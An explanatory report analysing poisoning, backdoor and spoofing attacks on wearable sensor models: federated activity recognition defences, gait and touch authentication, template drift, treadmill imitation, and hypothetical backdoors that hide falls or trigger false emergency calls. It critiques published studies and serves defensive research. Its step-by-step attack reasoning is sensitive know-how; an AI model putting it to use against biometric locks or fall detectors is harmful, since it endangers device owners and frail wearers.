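Suppose the server can see individual updates, and five watches send the values 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.90 for one weight. The 0.90 might come from an attacker, or from someone with a walking frame, whose slow steps the current model misclassifies as standing.

| Rule | Result | What happens to the 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.32 | It counts in full |
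| Size limit of 0.40 | 0.22 | The server cuts it to 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.20 | The server drops it, along with the 0.10 |
| Median | 0.20 | It counts only as a value above the middle |
| Krum | 0.12 | The server ignores it |

The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each weight and averages the rest. Krum works on whole updates. It adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and adopts only the update with the smallest total. In this example, Krum is configured for one attacker and compares each update with its two nearest neighbours.

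None of these rules can distinguish an update that reflects a limp from one that carries a backdoor. A size limit does the least harm to the person with the walking frame, because their update still moves the model in the right direction, but by less. The trimmed mean and the median can remove that person's influence on every weight where their update is extreme. If the model never learns their slow steps, it will keep classifying them as standing, and the person's watch will send another correction in the next round that is also rejected.

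Bagdasaryan and colleagues warn that combining updates by their median greatly reduces the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differs. They also found that Krum made their attack stronger. Krum selects a single update instead of averaging them all, so if it selects the attacker's, the other updates don't dilute it.

Some servers combine a size limit with random noise, so that no single participant has much visible influence on the model. With ten watches and a limit of 0.40, one watch can move the average by at most 0.04. Noise of about that size can blur an attacker's contribution, but it blurs the contribution from the walking frame just as much. The model can still learn a movement that thousands of people make, because their updates add up, but it may not learn one that only a single wearer makes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this approach only partly reduced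 the backdoor and lowered accuracy on the main task. In activity recognition, *Label Leakage* found that limits and noise gave little protection against recovering the labels, so the privacy benefit is also small. Shahid, Imteaj and Hossain's 2023 paper on wearables, listed on their laboratory's *Wearable AI* page, also concerns poisoning in noise-protected federated learning, though its title refers to data poisoning in general rather than backdoors.

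FLTrust, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, screens updates against a trusted example. The company collects a small, clean "root" dataset and trains on it to produce its own update in every round. It then gives each device a trust score:

trust score = max(0, cosine of the angle between the device's update and the server's)

An update scores 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's own update. If the angle between them is 90 degrees or more, it scores 0 and has no influence. The server rescales every update to the length of its own, which cancels the attacker's scaling factor, and then averages the updates, weighted by their scores.

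Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, including one of smartphone activity data, against several attacks, including the scaled backdoor. They report that it held up with a root dataset of fewer than 100 trusted examples. In UCI HAR, 100 consecutive windows cover just over two minutes of movement, so one employee could record the whole root dataset. But they also say that the root data must not differ too much from the participants' data overall. If the employee walks briskly, an update learned from slow steps with a walking frame may point in a very different direction and score close to 0. The company could include people with walking frames in the root dataset, but only if it anticipates the need.

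### Attacks and defences on UCI HAR

Bouchiha and colleagues ran a federated backdoor on UCI HAR as part of BackDFL, a benchmark that covers seven datasets. By default, they simulate 20 participants, three of them (15%) malicious. Each malicious participant poisons 25% of its data and gives the poisoned examples the target label. The benchmark's attacks do not include BadHAR, Zhang, Mi and Chen's January 2025 work on backdoors in activity recognition.

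The reported UCI HAR results cover one attack, Neurotoxin, which concentrates the backdoor in weights that honest participants barely change, so later honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. The experiments compared training through a central server with peer-to-peer training, in which devices exchange models directly with their neighbours.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, central server | Attack success, peer to peer |
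|---|---|---|---|
| M-Krum | Keeps the updates closest to one another | 16–21% | Not negligible, and longer-lasting |
| FLAME | Removes outliers, limits size and adds noise | 16–21% | Not negligible, and longer-lasting |
| SPP | Screens updates by similarity | 16–21% | About 100% |
| Weak-DP | Limits size and adds noise | Moderate to high, up to 84% | About 100% |
| DeepSight | Inspects the submitted models | Moderate to high, up to 84% | About 100% |

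With a central server, a plain limit on update size did about as badly as Weak-DP. This makes sense because Neurotoxin's updates are already small. Accuracy was at least 94% with every defence, so a developer could not have told from accuracy alone which ones had failed.

The 16–21% attack success that remains with the better defences may not come from a backdoor. With six activities, a model that ignores the trigger would score about 17% if the count included windows that already belonged to the target class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes, the best defences left 11–12%, close to the 10% that the same effect would produce. Bouchiha and colleagues define success as misclassification, which should rule this out, but they don't report a baseline without the trigger, which would settle the question.

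Peer-to-peer training is harder to defend because each device sees only its neighbours' models and judges them against its own, which gradually becomes poisoned too. Without a defence, the attack's peak success rate varied with the network's layout, from 65% in a large, regular network to 98% in a ring. Only two defences, UBAR and ABALANCE, brought the success rate to 21% or less by the end of training in all six layouts. UBAR screens updates by distance and by how well they perform on local data. ABALANCE, Bouchiha and colleagues' own method, adjusts its threshold for rejecting updates as training goes on.

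They also report the lowest accuracy among honest participants, which gives some idea of how much accuracy screening can take from them. The figures below are for peer-to-peer training on UCI HAR with the default settings.

| Defence | Accuracy for the worst-off participant | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| FLAME | 96.0% | 23.5% |
| ABALANCE | 94.9% | 23.2% |

FLAME and ABALANCE seem worthwhile here, since they lower the worst-off participant's accuracy by only one or two points. UBAR did much more harm in another test, where it rejected so many honest updates that the worst-off participant's accuracy fell to 76%, and it still didn't fully contain the attack.

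These results probably overstate how well the defences work. Bouchiha and colleagues call UCI HAR one of the lightest tasks and Neurotoxin one of the least stealthy attacks. A stronger attack, IBA, which tunes its trigger during training, succeeded at least 67% of the time against every defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Bouchiha and colleagues don't report results for IBA or A3FL on activity data.

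Three dishonest participants out of 20 is a large share. That might happen in a small trial, but the same 15% of a million watches is 150,000, and an attacker would need fake accounts or widespread malware to control that many.

The trigger is also somewhat removed from any movement a wearer could perform. The network takes UCI HAR's 561 precomputed features instead of the sensor signal, and Bouchiha and colleagues don't describe how they altered the features. Because the features are all computed from the same window of signal, changing a few of them directly can produce a combination that no movement would create.

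The finding that the defences do little harm to honest participants is the least certain result, because the simulated participants don't correspond to individual people. The benchmark divides the windows so that one participant gets mostly walking and another mostly lying down, but each can receive windows from many volunteers. No participant therefore has a distinctive gait for a defence to reject. UCI HAR records which volunteer supplied each window, so researchers could assign one volunteer to each simulated device and run the defences again. That test would still leave out the people most at risk of rejection, because the dataset has no older volunteers. Testing how the defences affect someone who uses a walking frame would require new recordings.

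## Authentication by gait and gesture

An activity model should label a walk "walking" no matter who is walking, whereas authentication by movement uses the same sensors to tell people apart. A phone checks whether the person carrying or handling it moves like its owner, and a backdoor would make it accept a stranger who produces the trigger.

### How a phone compares two walks

In one design, an encoder converts each window into numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point. When the owner sets up the phone, it stores the points from her movements as her template. It later accepts a person if the point from a new window is close enough to the template.

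Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers per window. If the owner's template is (0.8, 0.6), a later walk of hers might land at (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.28 away from the template. A stranger's walk at (−0.6, 0.8) is 1.41 away. A phone with a distance threshold of 0.5 accepts the owner and rejects the stranger.

Raising the threshold lets in more strangers, which increases the false acceptance rate (FAR), while lowering it locks the owner out more often. No setting avoids both errors, because an owner's points also move. *A Framework for Behavioral Biometric Authentication using Deep Metric Learning* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) lists sickness, injury and emotion among the things that change how a person moves. Its encoder verified people by gait with 94% accuracy on a dataset of 153 people. The paper presents such checks as a second factor alongside a PIN or fingerprint.

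### Pulling the trigger towards the owner

To arrange the points so that each person's windows land together, developers often train the encoder with triplet loss. It compares three windows at a time: an anchor from one person, a positive from the same person and a negative from someone else. With d for distance, the loss is

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin)

The loss is zero only when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin. *FaceNet* (2015) uses a version of this loss for face recognition, to keep each person's pictures apart from everyone else's.

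If the margin is 1, the positive is 0.4 from the anchor and the negative is 1.1 away, the loss is 0.4 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.3. Training keeps moving the points until the negative is at least 1 farther from the anchor than the positive is.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker copies the stranger's window, adds a trigger to the copy and relabels it as the owner's. The copy is now the positive and the original is still the negative. If the trigger hardly moves the copy's embedding at first, both windows are 1.1 from the anchor and the loss is 1.1 − 1.1 + 1 = 1. Training can reduce this loss only by separating two windows that differ only in the trigger, so the encoder has to learn to place windows with the trigger close to the owner's. Once the copy is 0.3 from the anchor and the original is 1.4 away, the loss is zero.

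The attacker must get a stranger's movements into the training data under the owner's name. A volunteer who contributes through their own account can't easily do that. They could let a friend perform the trigger during some of their sessions, but this would move the trigger's embedding towards the volunteer's own region, which would help the friend unlock only the volunteer's phone. Relabelling other people's data requires access to the stored labels or to the code that assembles the triplets.

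### A planted trigger in four phone tasks

*Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack on BehavePassDB, a dataset of touchscreen and inertial sensor recordings from people using their phones. The paper reports 51 users and four recording sessions. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey, gives 81 users for the same dataset, so Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues may have used only part of it.

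The users typed, read text, browsed a gallery and tapped the screen. None of these tasks involves walking, so the results concern how people handle a phone and provide little evidence about gait.

Lahrech and colleagues cut or padded every sequence to 50 time steps. The sensors took 200 readings a second, so if each time step is one reading, a sequence lasts a quarter of a second, less than a fifth of the 1.4 seconds a person typically takes to complete one walking cycle.

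They trained two encoders, an LSTM and a CNN, on triplets with a margin of 1, and each encoder turned a sequence into 32 numbers. The trigger was a constant, high value in the last four features of the last five time steps, 20 numbers in total. At 200 readings a second it would last 0.025 seconds, far too short for anyone to perform, so an attacker would have to edit the data. If the padding goes at the end, the trigger sits where a short sequence would otherwise contain only filler.

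The attacker in this scenario knows how the system processes data and roughly what kind of network it uses, but can't see the network's weights. Lahrech and colleagues call this "semi-white-box". They say the attacker alters a small fraction of the training data, but they don't give the fraction or the size of the trigger.

The table shows their results. The last column is the ASR minus the poisoned encoder's FAR.

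| Task | Encoder | FAR, clean encoder | FAR, poisoned encoder | ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | LSTM | 16% | 24% | 29% | +5 |
| Typing | CNN | 18% | 27% | 35% | +8 |
| Reading | LSTM | 18% | 23% | 31% | +8 |
| Reading | CNN | 20% | 26% | 36% | +10 |
| Gallery | LSTM | 26% | 32% | 25% | −7 |
| Gallery | CNN | 29% | 36% | 30% | −6 |
| Tapping | LSTM | 33% | 40% | 41% | +1 |
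| Tapping | CNN | 33% | 40% | 48% | +8 |

### How much the trigger adds

These encoders already accept many ordinary impostors, so the attack success rate that Lahrech and colleagues describe as high overstates the trigger's effect. For tapping with the LSTM, the encoder accepts 41% of impostors who use the trigger and 40% of those who don't. Across all eight rows, the trigger adds about 3 percentage points on average and at most 10. In the gallery task, impostors do better without it.

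The poisoning helps impostors more than the trigger does. It raises the FAR by 5 to 9 points, with an average of about 7. In the typing task with the LSTM, 16 of every 100 impostor attempts succeed before the poisoning, 24 succeed after it and 29 succeed with the trigger. An impostor who doesn't know about the backdoor therefore still gets 8 of the 13 extra acceptances. This seems to be partly the effect of wrong labels. The attacker labeled many strangers' movements as the owner's, and the encoder seems to have learned some of that without tying it to the trigger.

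Lahrech and colleagues don't make clear whether they measured the attack success rate on sequences that carry the trigger. They define it as the share of poisoned sequences that get past authentication, and they say that any sample with the trigger is likely to succeed. But in their threat model, the test impostors are unaltered and the attacker doesn't change the test inputs. The figures aren't evidence that a trigger works if the test sequences don't carry one, and if they do, the table shows that its effect is small and inconsistent.

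The experiment also lacks a clean-model control. A block of extreme values at the end of a sequence could move the sequence's embedding far even in an unpoisoned encoder, particularly an LSTM, which reads those values last. This could help or hurt the impostor, depending on where the embedding lands, and might explain the gallery result. The paper reports neither the number of test sequences nor results from repeated training runs, so differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

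Tapping has the highest attack success rates, so Lahrech and colleagues conclude that simple, repetitive tasks are more vulnerable. But tapping also has the highest FAR before anyone poisons the encoder, and subtracting the FAR shows that the trigger adds more in the reading task. Their finding that the CNN is more susceptible than the LSTM holds up better, since the difference between success rate and FAR is larger for the CNN in all four tasks. It also fits the earlier experiments on movement data, where a CNN learned short bursts of noise better than recurrent networks did.

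### The claim that the attack is stealthy

The paper compares the backdoor with two standard evasion attacks, FGSM and PGD, which use the encoder's weights to compute a change to each input. FGSM computes the change in one step, while PGD refines it over several. On encoders trained with clean data, FGSM succeeded 32–56% of the time and PGD 42–68%, compared with 25–48% for the backdoor.

Lahrech and colleagues argue that the backdoor makes up for its lower success by being harder to notice. They measured how well the encoder separates owners from impostors and found overall performance 10–20% worse under FGSM and PGD than under the backdoor, a change they say performance monitoring would easily detect. But these evasion attacks don't change the encoder, so other people's phones work exactly as before. The worse figures can only come from including the attacker's altered inputs in the test.

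Poisoning makes the encoder worse for everyone. It accepts rightful owners 3 to 9 percentage points less often, and its false acceptance rate (FAR) rises by a fifth to a half of its original value. A company that tracked how often its customers got locked out would be more likely to notice the backdoor than to notice the evasion attacks.

### An owner who arrives after training

Attacks on face verification have achieved much higher success rates. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a "master key" attack by Guo and colleagues on a network that decides whether two pictures show the same person. The poisoned network classifies any pair as a match if one picture shows a particular face. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on clean data was 94%. *Versatile Backdoor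 Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) reports a success rate of up to 98.98%, also with 1% poisoning. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker designs and trains the whole network, and so has far more control than a data contributor.

A master key would be valuable because phone owners usually aren't in the training data. The manufacturer trains the encoder on volunteers, and a customer adds her template later. An attacker who ties a trigger to one volunteer can impersonate that volunteer, but this doesn't unlock a stolen phone that belongs to someone else. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) addresses this problem for voices and notes that earlier backdoor methods can't be used directly.

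The speaker paper calls tying one trigger to every volunteer the most straightforward approach. This can fail if the phone compares distances. Suppose a good encoder places ten people at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the centre, so that any two are 1.41 apart. The point at distance 1 from the centre that is equally close to all ten is still 1.17 from each, so a phone with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it for every owner. A network that takes both samples as input and outputs yes or no doesn't have this limit, because it can learn to output yes whenever one of them contains the trigger.

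An attacker could instead plant a trigger at the position of one typical person and hope that the new owner moves like them. With a FAR of 5%, this would work on about one phone in twenty, which is no better than an impostor who walks normally. Eight triggers at unrelated positions would unlock about a third of phones (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%) if the phone allowed eight attempts, but eight different people taking turns would do equally well without any poisoning.

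Lahrech and colleagues don't make clear whether they tied the trigger to one person or to many. If each poisoned triplet had an anchor from a different person, the encoder would have had to place samples with the trigger close to people it was also learning to keep apart. That could explain some of the weak results.

### Templates that learn from their user

The attacker can poison the owner's template instead of the encoder. Because people's appearance and movements change, some systems update the template with samples they have recently accepted. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) describes an attack on such updates in face recognition. The attacker submits a series of samples that lie between the owner's and their own. Each is close enough to the template for the system to accept, and each moves the template a little closer to the attacker's face, until the system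 accepts that face too. The attacker's unaltered face then works as the trigger.

An invented example shows how this might work with gait. The owner's walk is at 0 on a line and the attacker's is at 5. The phone accepts any walk within 2 of a stored sample and stores every walk it accepts. At first it rejects the attacker's natural walk. But if the attacker manages a walk at 2, the phone accepts and stores it, and will then do the same for a walk at 4. The attacker's natural walk is now only 1 away from a stored sample, so the phone accepts it. The phone also keeps the owner's samples, so it still accepts her walk and she has no reason to notice.

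The attack is harder if the phone keeps a single running average. Suppose each accepted walk moves the average 30% of the way towards the new sample. The attacker does best by walking at a distance of 2 from the average each time, which shifts it by 0.6, so they need five accepted walks to bring it to 3. The phone then accepts the attacker but rejects the owner, who is 3 away. The owner's own walks during the attack would also pull the average back.

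A gait version of the attack would need a phone that learns from walks it has accepted. Wang and colleagues propose something similar, in which the phone uses its own decisions to schedule retraining so that it can adapt to changes in behaviour. The attacker would also need to borrow the phone several times while the owner kept using it in between, which would be easier for a flatmate or colleague than for a street thief.

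The attacker would also have to produce the walks in between. The dictionary study discussed below found that people on a treadmill can reproduce a setting fairly well, which could help an attacker. When someone repeated the same thigh lift, the distributions of their accelerometer readings overlapped by 89%, compared with 63–68% for different thigh lifts. But the same adjustment affects people differently. Walking faster raised the number of peaks on one sensor axis for one person and lowered it for another. The attacker would need to learn how each adjustment changes their own readings, with only the phone's acceptance or rejection of each attempt as feedback.

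### Copying the walk instead

A thief who has no access to the training data or template can try to copy the owner's walk. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (Kumar, Isik and Phoha, 2020) reviews several early studies that suggested this was very hard. Mjaaland and colleagues trained six imitators over five sessions of about an hour each and a seventh for six weeks, and the six could not match the target. Some of the imitators looked almost identical to the target, but their sensor readings remained far from the target's. Muaaz and Mayrhofer used people trained in mimicking body language, and none succeeded.

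Kumar and colleagues therefore ignored how the walk looked and tried to match the sensor readings. Their attack has four steps:

1. Get recordings of the owner's walk, for example through an app that offers a shopping deal and reads the motion sensors.
2. Find the most similar walk among the imitator's own recordings, and set the treadmill to the speed that produced it, with the same step length, step width and thigh lift.
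3. Compare five features of the signal, such as its range and number of peaks, with the owner's.
4. Tell the imitator what to change, such as "walk faster", and repeat until more than 70% of the values of every feature fall within the owner's range.

One imitator copied 18 people in this way. The average false acceptance rate (FAR) was 4% for ordinary impostors and 26% for the imitator. It went from 2% to 41% for systems that label a window by its most similar training examples, the method closest to comparing a point with a template.

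The follow-up, *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (Kumar, Isik and Mohan, 2023), replaced individual training with a dictionary of prerecorded walks. Nine people of different builds walked on a treadmill at varied settings, producing 178 patterns, and the researchers tried every pattern on the models of 55 other users. With the most successful pattern for each user, the average FAR rose from 6% to 59%. The paper's review of related work gives 32–40%, which matches its results for a different measure, the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

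The 59% is a best case, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which of the 178 patterns would work. Choosing the best result also inflates the success rate through luck. If each of a pattern's roughly 18 windows had an independent 6% chance of acceptance, the best of 178 patterns would still reach about 25% on average. Luck can't explain all of the increase to 59%, but the attack would probably be less successful with a pattern chosen beforehand.

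Some users were also much safer than others. With the accelerometer alone and the most resistant type of model, no pattern achieved a success rate above the ordinary FAR for 11 of the 55 users. When the model combined four sensors, that number rose to 18.

An attacker who can send feature values directly to the model may not need any walking data. In *iCTGAN*, Mo and Kumar (2022) fed random feature values to ordinary gait authentication models, which accepted 12% of them on UCI HAR, which has 30 volunteers, 4.75% on a phone dataset and 7.75% on a smartwatch dataset. At 12%, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to be accepted.

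| Attack | What the attacker needs | Ordinary FAR | Acceptance under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (Lahrech and colleagues) | Access to training data, and to the signal in use | 23–40% | 25–48% |
| Treadmill imitation (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) | Recordings of the owner, a treadmill and a trained imitator | 4% | 26% |
| Best walk from a dictionary (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) | A dictionary of walks and a way to choose from it | 6% | 59% |

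The rates come from different people, tasks and models, so they allow only a rough comparison of the attacks. But both imitation attacks raised the false acceptance rate (FAR) by at least 22 percentage points, while the trigger raised it by at most 10, measured from the poisoned encoder's ordinary FAR.

### When a backdoor would be worth planting

An attacker needs to be able to edit the signal to use the trigger that Lahrech and colleagues tested, and anyone who can do that could replay the owner's walk instead. According to Wang and colleagues, phones in 2020 let any app read the motion sensors, so a malicious app could have recorded the walk. In the treadmill experiment, the models accepted genuine walks 89% of the time on average, and an exact replay should be accepted about as often unless the phone detects it. For an attacker without a recording, Chathoth and Lee's generated changes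 reached 91% on gait with no tampering in training.

A trigger performed with the body would make more sense, because the thief would need neither access to the signal nor a recording of the owner. It could also work on owners whose walk nobody in a gait dictionary can match. The thief would have to know the movement, and the phone would have to be running a poisoned model.

A backdoor is most useful to an attacker who supplies the encoder to a manufacturer. An attacker who imitates a user's movements has to start again with each victim, while a master key in a shared encoder could unlock every phone that uses it. The supplier also controls the training, as the attacker did in the face experiments. But the phone may still require a PIN or fingerprint, and if it verifies the user continuously, a thief would have to repeat the movement every few seconds.

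An owner can give a friend access without a backdoor by having the friend walk with the phone during setup.

A backdoor would also have to be very reliable if the system combines several windows. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a car might unlock only after five matching windows in a row. If windows are independent, a trigger that works in 29% of windows would open the car about once in 500 attempts, and one that works in 90% would open it 59% of the time. A trigger would have to work in 98% of windows to open the car nine times out of ten.

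## Fall detection and health tracking

A fall detector that misses a fall may leave someone on the floor without help, and a false alarm may send an ambulance to someone who is fine. A backdoor could in principle cause either error, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that planted one in a fall detector or otherwise poisoned a fall dataset. Briston and colleagues used only datasets without falls, as did Chathoth and Lee. Shahid and colleagues describe a fall being classified as sitting, but only as a hypothetical example. Claims about backdoored fall detectors therefore rest on how the detectors work and on attacks involving other activities.

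### From impact to emergency call

The accelerometer's total reading, √(x² + y² + z²), drops from its resting value of 9.81 m/s² towards 0 as a person falls, jumps when they hit the floor, and returns to about 9.81 once they lie still. A free fall from 0.8 metres takes 0.4 seconds, or 20 readings at a sampling rate of 50 per second.

Early detectors used fixed rules to identify this pattern. The 2014 survey *Pervasive Healthcare* describes one phone-based detector that used two acceleration thresholds and another that looked for the free-fall stage. A hypothetical rule would raise an alarm if total acceleration fell below 4 m/s² and then rose above 25 m/s² within a second. It would miss someone who slid slowly down a wall, and it might react to someone jumping off a step.

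Apple describes what its watches do after a fall:

1. When the watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows an alert. The wearer can call for help or dismiss it.
2. If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for an answer and doesn't call automatically.
3. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown and the alert gets louder.
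4. If nobody cancels, the watch calls the emergency services, plays a recorded message and gives its location. It also notifies the wearer's emergency contacts.

Apple doesn't mention free fall or say which steps use a trained model. Google's Pixel Watch uses a trained model to distinguish hard falls from movements such as burpees, according to Cormie (2023) in *How Google Pixel Watch knows when you fall*. The watch waits for about 30 seconds of stillness before it sounds the alarm, and calls for help after about a minute without movement or a response. Google's product managers told Hagen, in *Q&A*, that the detector also uses a barometer to measure the change in height, and that stillness contributes to its decision. They describe the chance to cancel and the call for help as later steps. The trained model therefore seems to control whether the sequence starts, while ordinary software runs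 the countdown and places the call.

Some detectors combine a trained model with a separate threshold. Which attack the threshold blocks depends on how the developer connects the two.

| Design | Backdoor that hides a fall | Backdoor that fakes a fall |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | Can work | Can work |
| The model runs only after an impact passes the threshold | Can work | Also needs a hard jolt |
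| Either the model or the threshold can raise the alarm | Fails if the impact passes the threshold | Can work |

A backdoor in the classifier doesn't stop a conscious wearer from calling for help by hand, so it would do the most harm to someone who is unconscious or can't reach the watch.

### Where the training falls come from

Falls are rare and dangerous to record. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, analysed 143 real-world falls from sensors worn on the lower back, and called this the most extensive collection to date. They note that most existing studies test detectors on falls simulated in a laboratory. An attacker who added 20 fabricated falls to a collection of that size would control 12% of its falls.

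Google collected data from people in harnesses who deliberately lost their balance, and from simulations based on videos of real falls. An outsider would find it hard to contribute to this data, but watch owners can also opt in to sharing data. Google says this covers motion data from events the watch detected as falls. 9to5Google reports that the option is off by default and that Google doesn't link the data to the user's account.

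A dishonest owner therefore can't upload any recording they like, but they could perform a trigger during a staged fall and then tap "I'm OK". If the developer used that answer as the label, the training set would gain a hard fall with a trigger, marked "no fall", which is the kind of example an attacker needs to hide later falls. Neither Cormie nor Hagen explains how Google labels shared events. A careful developer wouldn't rely on the button alone, because people also tap "I'm OK" after real falls that didn't hurt them.

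### Hiding a fall

To hide falls, the attacker chooses an ordinary activity as the target class, or "no fall" if the detector has only two classes. The trigger has to be present in the same window as the impact. Since a falling person doesn't choose their movements, the trigger would have to come from their usual way of walking, from something attached to the device, or from software.

A wearer who drags one foot could accidentally activate a backdoor if the movement resembles a trigger planted for another purpose. In image models, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that everyday accessories often activated backdoors whose intended trigger was a bandana. If a backdoor made a two-class fall detector output "no fall", the wearer would get no warning that it was active, because "no fall" is also the correct output for every ordinary step.

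A fall interrupts the gait, which may prevent a gait-based trigger from hiding the fall. With UCI HAR's window lengths, every impact lands in two overlapping windows. The later window includes at most 1.28 seconds before the impact, and the fall takes up about 0.4 seconds of that. This leaves at most 0.88 seconds of walking, while a full walking cycle takes a second or more at an ordinary pace. A trigger that needs a full cycle can't be complete in that window, so the detector could still raise the alarm if the window contains enough of the fall. A detector that cuts one long window around each impact would leave more room for the trigger.

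A carer who wanted to hide falls that happened while they had left someone unattended would have much easier options than a backdoor. On an Apple Watch, they could turn off Fall Detection through the paired phone, or turn off Wrist Detection, which stops the watch from calling emergency services automatically. They could also answer the alert themselves and say that the wearer didn't fall, which would stop Apple's Health app from automatically recording the fall.

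A backdoor would leave the settings unchanged. The carer could attach a loose charm that rattles against the watch, and a fall would produce the rattle without any deliberate movement. This works only if someone has already trained the detector to respond to that rattle, and no published experiment appears to have tried it. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, physically interfered with accelerometers to poison a detector that monitors factory machines, though a machine bolted to the floor is a much easier target than a moving wrist.

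Software is the most practical way to add the trigger. Perez and Zeadally (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Wearable Sensing Technologies* that attacks on wearables can take place on the device, while data is in transit or at the remote service. A compromised app that can edit the sensor stream doesn't need to know when the wearer will fall. It could add the trigger to every window of a two-class detector's input, and nothing would seem wrong until the wearer fell.

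The app may not need a backdoor either. It could cap every reading at 20 m/s², which would remove most of a hard impact but leave much of ordinary walking intact. Capping would also defeat a separate threshold of 25 m/s², which a small trigger would not do because it leaves the impact in the data. The app could also try evasion, altering the readings to fool a clean model. Chathoth and Lee's generated changes made clean classifiers give the chosen label at least 95% of the time for each of the six activities in UCI HAR. It is unknown whether such small changes could disguise a fall, which produces a much larger signal. Their attack also targets a cloud service, while the Pixel Watch detects falls on the watch itself, so an attacker would have to alter the readings there.

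A backdoor would be more useful if the attacker controls only one of a system's several sensors. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* studies evasion by an attacker who has hacked an ankle sensor but can't access the sensors on the chest and wrist. If that attacker capped the ankle readings, the other two sensors would still record the impact. A model with a backdoor could have learned to let a pattern in the ankle readings override the chest and wrist data.

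### Causing a false alarm

A backdoor that causes false alarms has "fall" as its target class, and the wearer can perform the trigger deliberately. A wearer who wants an ambulance has little reason to use such a backdoor, since they can call one or stage a fall. Google tested its watch on stunt performers who fell on purpose, and Unadkat, one of the product managers, told Hagen that the watch detected their different types of fall.

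If the trigger occurs in the wearer's normal gait, the watch might keep sounding the alarm while they walk. Apple's rule against automatic calls while the wearer is moving would prevent most of the emergency calls. The wearer might still get tired of the alarms and turn off fall detection, and then the watch would miss their real falls. A carer could cause a false alarm by putting on the watch and dropping onto a mattress. A compromised app could cause one by replaying a recorded fall followed by a minute of stillness.

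A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants to flood the emergency services with calls from many watches. Suppose 100,000 watches share a backdoor triggered by a double wrist twist. At the rate Kerber and colleagues measured, about 0.4 a day per person, everyday movement would set it off 40,000 times a day. If the wearer then stayed still and missed the countdown 1% of the time, the watches would make 400 false calls a day. The 1% is invented, and the real figure could be far lower, because people who have just twisted a wrist twice are usually awake and able to cancel.

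MobiHealthNews' *Google's Pixel Watch adds fall detection* cites a New York Times report that crash and fall detection on iPhones and Apple Watches sometimes inundated emergency dispatchers in skiing towns with false alerts. These alerts were accidental and aren't evidence of a backdoor, but they show the effect a flood of false calls can have.

### Twenty falls among 10,000 windows

A developer could easily overlook a backdoor that hides falls, because falls make up so little of the data. Suppose a test set has 10,000 windows, 20 of which contain falls, and the attacker's trigger works on every fall. These numbers and those below are invented. Recall is the share of falls the detector catches.

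| Detector and test | Falls caught | False alarms | Overall accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean detector, no trigger | 18 of 20 | 30 | 99.68% | 90% |
| Clean detector, trigger added to falls | 17 of 20 | 30 | 99.67% | 85% |
| Poisoned detector, no trigger | 18 of 20 | 30 | 99.68% | 90% |
| Poisoned detector, trigger added to falls | 0 of 20 | 30 | 99.50% | 0% |
| Detector that always answers "no fall" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.80% | 0% |

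With the trigger, the poisoned detector misses every fall, but its accuracy drops by only 0.18 points. The useless detector in the last row has the highest accuracy.

Ordinary recall doesn't reveal the backdoor either, since it is 90% for both detectors when the trigger is absent. Comparing recall on the same falls with and without the trigger does reveal it. The trigger lowers recall by 90 points in the poisoned detector and by 5 in the clean one, so poisoning accounts for nearly all of the poisoned detector's loss. This test requires a known or suspected trigger. If the trigger is part of someone's gait, a developer might notice that the detector misses all of that person's falls, but only by reporting recall for each person separately. With two falls each from ten people, missing both of one person's falls would lower overall recall by at most 10 points, which could easily be due to chance.

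Twenty falls are also too few to rule out a weaker backdoor. Even if the detector caught all 20 with the trigger present, it could miss up to 14% of such falls, at 95% confidence. With 143 falls, as in Palmerini and colleagues' collection, a perfect result would lower that limit to about 2%, if the falls were independent. Researchers could run this test in software by adding a trigger to copies of real recordings.

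For a backdoor that causes false alarms, the developer should count false alarms per day with and without the trigger, because a low rate per window can still mean many alarms per day. With windows like UCI HAR's, 30 false alarms among 9,980 ordinary windows would be 30 in about three and a half hours, or up to 135 in a 16-hour day.

### When the wearer wants the wrong label

In health tracking, the attacker may be the person wearing the device. What they gain depends on the decision someone bases on the labels. Sah and Ghasemzadeh list patient rehabilitation and medicine adherence among the uses of activity recognition. No published experiment appears to have tested a backdoor in these settings or in insurance, so any comparison with simpler ways of cheating is an inference.

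If an insurer or employer rewards activity, the wearer wants more windows labelled "walking". They can get them without a backdoor by shaking the phone, fastening it to a dog or lending it to a friend who runs. A movement trigger would take more effort, because a one-second twist affects only one or two windows, and faking half an hour of walking would take between 700 and 1,400 twists. A clip that made the device vibrate continuously could act as a trigger without that effort, but a cheap motor that swings the phone like a walker's arm could also fake the walking, without any poisoning. A backdoor would be more attractive if the insurer used a second check to reject shaking and the trigger could get past it.

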